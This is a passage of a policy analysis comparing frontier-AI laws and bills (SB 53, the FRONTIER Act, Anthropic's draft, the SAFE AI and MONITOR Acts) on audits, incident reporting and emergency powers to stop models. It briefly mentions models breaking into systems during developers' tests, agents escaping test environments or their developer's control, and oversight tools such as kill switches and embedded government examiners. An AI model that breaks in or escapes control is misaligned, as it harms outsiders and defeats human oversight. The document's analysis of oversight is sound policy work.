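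The invented company could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its annual revenue, for a first violation in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the failed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the company's model would cost about $280 million to train, so those caps would have been $28 million and $84 million.

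The main penalty clauses in the state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up in the lower tier, with a frontier model and less than $500 million in revenue, must report incidents and publish basic facts, but it faces no fine under those clauses if it fails to do so.

### How duties accumulate in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would close that gap by applying its fines of up to $1 million per violation to every frontier developer. Each day counts as a new violation, so a company that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million.

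Every developer above the compute threshold would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. That report would have to include any risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but only large developers would need a framework. The start-up in the earlier example, which spends $2 billion a year on AI development, would therefore have no duty to test its model for catastrophic risk.

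A large developer would also have to publish and follow a framework, register with the Commerce Department, report on the risks of internal use, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The Under Secretary for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks. This power may be the bill's largest advance on the state laws, since the government could require a particular test or a measurable threshold.

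A very large developer would have all these duties and would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would assess the company continuously, including its internal use of models, and report to both the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was correcting any faults, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the corrections were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

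This could take about two years to set up. If the bill became law in July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until about the end of that year to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its licence six months later, very large developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while an IVO assesses whether the framework's tests and limits are adequate. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give every new model a 50-question virology test and to add safeguards if the model scores above 90%. A model scores 85%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. An auditor would confirm that the company kept its promise. An IVO would have to judge whether a 50-question test can show that a model is safe, and whether 90% is a sensible limit.

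Compliance audits can favor companies with weak frameworks, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing development can't be found in violation for continuing. The state laws also let a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still pass its next audit.

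Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The auditor does independently verify the company's conduct, and also checks whether the framework addresses all ten required topics. This second check makes the Illinois audit slightly broader than the federal one. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's thresholds and safeguards are good enough.

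IVOs would make that judgement, but the company would choose and pay its own IVO. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules and to revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence. Letting the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each company would deal with the problem more directly.

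Independent experts may be hard to find, because the same small group of people moves between research, government and AI companies. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives California's incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries that victims can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, were caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this protection, the main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing a licence, and careless work could go unnoticed for years. If an IVO wrongly approved five models, each with a 1% annual chance of causing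 a catastrophe, the chance of five years passing without one would be 78% (0.99^25).

Another weakness is that the text from the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't expressly make it an offence to fall short of the safety standard, though it requires a company to describe how it is responding to an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary could write rules that make corrections compulsory. Without such rules, a company could publish an unfavourable report and carry on, unless the risk was imminent enough for an emergency order.

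### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The IVO would apply the bill's standard that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that means comparing expected values, a company could skip cheap safeguards. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A safeguard that halved the risk for $100 million a year would prevent $5 billion a year in expected losses, but the model would still pass if the company omitted it.

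A better test would consider each safeguard separately and require it if its cost, including benefits lost to users, is less than the expected harm it prevents. Under this test, the company would have to add the $100 million safeguard. The test also avoids estimating the model's total benefits, which depend heavily on what the model is compared with. If people could get $19 billion of the $20 billion in benefits from the previous model, the new one adds only $1 billion and would fail the bill's test. The bill doesn't specify which comparison to use.

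Nobody can currently estimate the chance of disaster well enough to apply the bill's standard to a borderline model. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 10% a year, the expected loss is anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the IVO can't tell whether the model passes. The standard could still identify extreme cases, such as a model with small benefits and safeguards that anyone can bypass.

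IVOs would probably try to break a company's safeguards, compare them with the best available ones, and look for cheap improvements. This would be useful, and the bill allows it because each licence applicant proposes its own measures and methods. But if those methods differ, companies will have a reason to choose the most lenient IVO. The Under Secretary would therefore need to set demanding minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill also allows.

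Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, supports the bill. It takes no donations from companies, so it has no obvious financial stake, but it is endorsing its own proposal.

### The first year of SB 53

There is little public evidence yet on how well SB 53 works. California is due to begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes the law as a way to "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It calls the law a critical first step that should produce evidence for later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have already copied much of it.

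SB 53 relies more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they do. Ziosi et al. conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The break-ins during Irregular's tests support the point about incidents, since SB 53 probably didn't require the companies to report them.

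*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that nothing in the law systematically checks compliance, and cites California's own expert report, which concluded that transparency alone is insufficient. These positions are compatible, since transparency can be the right starting point and still be insufficient. The 2026 evidence, including Anthropic's revision of its first account of the break-ins, mostly supports adding checks.

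The EU has even less of an enforcement record. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a formal case against a frontier developer, but four months is too short to tell whether it will enforce the rules firmly.

### Whether federal rules should replace state laws

The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. Its July 2025 action plan proposed restricting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, according to CSIS. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. Congress had already dropped a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill in 2025.

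The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want one national standard, but with much heavier duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives avoiding a patchwork of state rules as one reason for the bill. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The summary refers to "new" duties but names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so courts might have to decide how much of those laws remains in force.

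State protections for whistleblowers might remain in force under the FRONTIER Act. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's final law does not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, had a section on whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act has none, and it doesn't list whistleblower rules among the subjects that states may not regulate.

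Free-market critics object mainly to the number of different rules. In testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads," Adam Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country and that California and New York should not set policy for everyone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute similarly told *Reason* that state experiments work only while their effects stay within the state. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the states to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

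The worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable for AI law in general but much weaker for frontier models, where only three states have laws and most of the definitions are shared. A company could meet all three states' deadlines for reporting incidents by reporting within 72 hours. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider how Illinois's duties can fit into the programmes they may already have for California and New York. State charges could still add up. If 50 states each charged five developers equal shares of the cost of an office with a $5 million annual budget, each developer would pay $50 million a year.

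Existing state laws also offer a way to avoid duplication without a federal ban on state laws. New York can let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois goes further and can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own, if that law also requires independent audits. The FRONTIER Act might well qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois bars its own cities from regulating frontier models.

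Safety groups don't object to federal rules, but many want states to be free to pass stricter ones. The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation organised in September asked Congress to allow this. The FRONTIER Act is already stricter than the state laws in several ways, so safety advocates would lose little at first from a ban on state laws. They would lose more if the federal rules became outdated and states could not respond. This is a serious concern because the bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If the ban took effect when the bill became law, there would also be a gap of up to a year between the end of the state duties on frameworks and the start of the federal ones. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applied.

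Other critics doubt that developers should be the main target of regulation. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. Hospitals and banks need their own rules, but those rules wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, which happened during developers' tests.

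LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, but Congress must pass it before the session ends in early January, or members will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the next Congress to want heavy regulation. He notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and sees this as a chance for lighter rules. The veto gives the White House considerable influence, but it can't override state laws nationwide without help from Congress. Members who want stricter duties could offer the White House a ban on state rules in exchange.

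## Who can stop a model, and when

A fine can punish a developer for breaking a rule, but it doesn't take a dangerous model out of use. The strictest response is to bar a company from developing, using or releasing the model. The European Commission has had a power of this kind since August 2026. It can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer for refusing. It doesn't appear to have used this power yet.

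A government with the power to stop AI models may stop a safe one or let a dangerous one through. Better tests reduce both errors, but with any given test, officials can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Suppose 10 of 500 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would catch nine dangerous models and miss one, but also flag 49 safe ones. If officials stopped every flagged model, about 84% of the models they stopped would be safe.

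Stopping a safe model costs more the longer the stop lasts. If a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users, stopping it for 45 days costs them about $2.5 billion. Suppose that 45 days is enough to find and fix any danger, and that a dangerous model would do $100 billion in damage. The stop is then worthwhile if the model has more than a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. For a 135-day stop, that chance would have to be above 7.4%. Officials can therefore justify a short stop with much weaker evidence than a long one.

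Licensing systems and emergency powers also differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under licensing, a model stays unreleased until an official approves it, whereas under emergency powers the company can release it unless an official intervenes. Licensing officials have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them for an approved product that kills people and rarely notices a good one that arrives late. Officials with emergency powers have a reason to hesitate, because the company will protest immediately and nobody can see a disaster they prevented.

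### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The final order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer could formally decline to give access and release its model anyway.

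Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. Anthropic restored them on July 1, after 19 days.

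OpenAI was next, confirming on June 26 that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to decide that competition. Being unable to predict the next delay may hurt companies more, because customers will hesitate to build a business on a model that could become unavailable without warning.

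### Why critics call this licensing

In October, the national security law publication Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The argument is that a company that saw the government withdraw a rival's best models after the order will probably treat a request for early access, or for a limited release, as a condition of selling its own.

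The administration says it has created no licence, and in a narrow legal sense this looks right, because no rule requires a developer to apply for approval. But the critics are more persuasive that the arrangement works like a licence in practice. It also lacks some of the protections of a real licensing system, in which an applicant can usually read the standard, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. The White House has kept its framework secret, so competitors and customers can't tell what a developer had to do to get its model released.

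Export controls are also a poor way to stop dangerous models. They exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they provide no test for when a model is too dangerous for Americans to use. They generally exempt public information, so they would do little about open weights. Courts have been sceptical of agencies that claim major new powers without clear permission from Congress, so a permanent system built on export controls would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

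The government's role has kept growing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would replace this improvisation with a written procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier developer, including start-ups in the lowest tier.

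The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year already presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and look for harm that is about to happen. The difference could decide most cases, so Congress should specify in the text which meaning applies.

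An order could restrict a model only for certain users, uses or means of access, or only while a safeguard is missing. The Secretary could, for example, let a company keep selling access to a model through its own servers but forbid it to publish the weights. If the model later turned out to be safe, a limited order would have done much less harm than a complete ban.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

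The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary can pick the hearing officer.

The timetable is tight for the government as well. If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back on sale.

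A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The order must state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. The government therefore needs more evidence the longer a stop lasts, which fits the reasoning about short and long stops.

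The final order must rest on a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, and the assessment must then use those methods. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

### Courts, penalties and the President

No court could review a provisional order before a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose its main product for more than six weeks before it could bring an ordinary legal challenge. After that, it could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but not merely because its conclusion about the risk was debatable.

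Violating an order would cost a company up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay. The stronger deterrents are an injunction, which a court would have to grant if a company violated the order, and up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully violated it.

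The bill would also restrict the government. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes these orders as the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The text names the President. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls against Anthropic's largest models on those grounds. Commerce could still have acted that same day through a provisional order, but it would have had to state its reasons and send Congress a copy within three days.

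The restriction has two gaps. First, an administration could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from a rival state. Second, the restriction and the emergency power both apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. The Secretary couldn't stop those models with an emergency order, but the government could try other laws without the bill's deadlines or hearings. The government would therefore have to follow a stricter procedure for the largest models than for smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

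### Anthropic's draft and the 50-casualty line

Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* obtained in October, would require a judge's decision before the government could stop a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test developers' models. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to stop the release.

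Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it risked causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that the risk would have to be imminent.

The casualty figure attracted the most ridicule. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem", and critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused the company of letting technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, replies in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that setting a threshold for one power doesn't mean that smaller harms are acceptable. Neely still questions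 whether the companies that would be liable should write the first draft of the test.

The threshold of 50 deaths comes from California's law and also appears in the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic didn't invent it. But the draft would also bar every other federal department, agency and office from suspending a model. Nobody in the executive branch could stop a model that threatened 40 lives, so the threshold matters much more than it does in a law that leaves other agencies' powers intact.

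A threshold based on severity can also give odd results because it ignores likelihood. A model almost certain to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold, while one with a 1% chance of killing 60, an expected toll of less than one death, could exceed it if a judge accepted that the risk was imminent. A test that combined severity and likelihood would work better, at least where anyone can estimate the probabilities.

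The more serious criticism is about speed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Commerce acted in June without waiting for a judge, which supports this argument. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so a court-first system need not be slow. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh disputed test results very quickly, while excellent lawyers argued for a company with a lot of money at stake.

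Requiring a judge's approval would ensure that someone outside the administration reviews the decision before a company loses its product, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge's approval within about a week.

Anthropic said the draft reflected the framework it had published in June. Quartz (2026) describes that framework as giving the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the October version after safety advocates objected to it.

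### Approval before release

Several members of Congress want models checked before release, rather than an emergency power to use afterwards. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a plan that would bar the release of any covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal safety standards. NIST would write the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, agents that escape test environments, and AI that improves itself.

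Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and requires a licence, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The Act would also rely on independent verification organisations for testing. Schiff had called for monitors inside the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that only a law could make every developer accept them.

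The SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Senator Kelly's plan for federal examiners has a similar aim. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Act on November 19, and Targeted News Service carries their announcement of a full discussion draft on December 2.

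Government evaluators inside a company would have better evidence than officials who wait for a report. They could see failed tests, staff objections and records of what an agent did, so they wouldn't have to rely on a first account as favourable as Anthropic's was of its break-ins in July. They might come to see problems as the company does, which has happened to bank examiners, but rotating them between companies would help. The government would also have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

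The SAFE AI Act is unusual in dealing with the speed of development. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, which no test at release could do. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, probably including break-ins like those of 2026.

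The bill's main weakness is timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. Some delay is unavoidable because somebody has to write the tests first, but Congress could bring in simple tests early and add harder ones as they become available.

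Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require less of developers than either of these bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification, but it would let the government block dangerous models.

A Senate draft from September combined a power to block unsafe models with a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Negotiators wanted both, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care works mostly through the threat of a lawsuit, so it influences what a company does before release without requiring an official to approve each model. It would do little to restrain a company that underestimates the risks of its own model.

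| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice since June 2026 | Federal officials | A secret framework | Access up to 30 days before release | Released, since the framework is formally voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | As soon as the developer receives the order | Released |
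| Anthropic's October draft | Federal judge | Outside evaluator's findings | After a report within 72 hours and a court ruling | Released |
| Cantwell's outline | Independent auditor | Audit against NIST standards | Before release | Stays unreleased |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification | Before release | Stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Tests by government staff | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Stays unreleased until tested |

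Approval before release works best for dangers that tests can reveal, such as a model's skill at building exploits. It does less to prevent harm from faults that appear only in use, or from abilities that nobody thought to test for. A government that licensed models would therefore still need an emergency power to stop them after release.

### Weights that are already public

No official can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The FRONTIER Act's orders reach further than most, covering versions of a model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It might bind a website that hosted the weights for the developer, but almost certainly not a stranger who downloaded them or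 a foreign laboratory that trained a new model on them.

The bill also gives the government little warning. A developer can publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, so the Secretary might first hear of a start-up's dangerous open-weight model after thousands of people had copied it. Requiring developers to notify the government 30 days before publishing a frontier model's weights would fix this with little extra work, and none for developers who keep their weights private.

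Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The requirement makes sense for closed models, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. But developers can't keep that ability once anyone can download a model's weights, so a strict reading of the bill would forbid open releases of the models it covers. If Congress wants to forbid them, it should vote explicitly on doing so.

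Cantwell's plan deals with open models more directly, through separate standards aimed at reducing catastrophic misuse. An audit before release would be the last useful chance to apply those standards, but American rules have little power over foreign developers. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. A provisional order and one final order together last about four and a half months, so an open model with similar abilities could appear before the first renewal.

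This weakens the case for a long ban on a model whose dangerous knowledge other models will soon have. A ban is still worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair software, or if the problem is the model's own behaviour.

### The change of Congress

None of these bills is law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

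Democrats will then control Congress, which should help supporters of stricter rules. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to lead it. But the stricter bills need Republican votes to overcome a likely Senate filibuster or a presidential veto, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, hasn't formally joined Trahan's revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

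The sponsors have also changed their position on state laws. The original FRONTIER Act and the September Senate draft would both have overridden some of them. Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The change may please safety groups, but it drops the override of state laws, which is what the White House most wanted from a federal law.

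An emergency power probably has the best chance of passing, because members of both parties have already sponsored one and even Anthropic's draft lets the government block a model. Developers also have a reason to accept it, since a law with hearings and deadlines would protect them better than the procedure that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.
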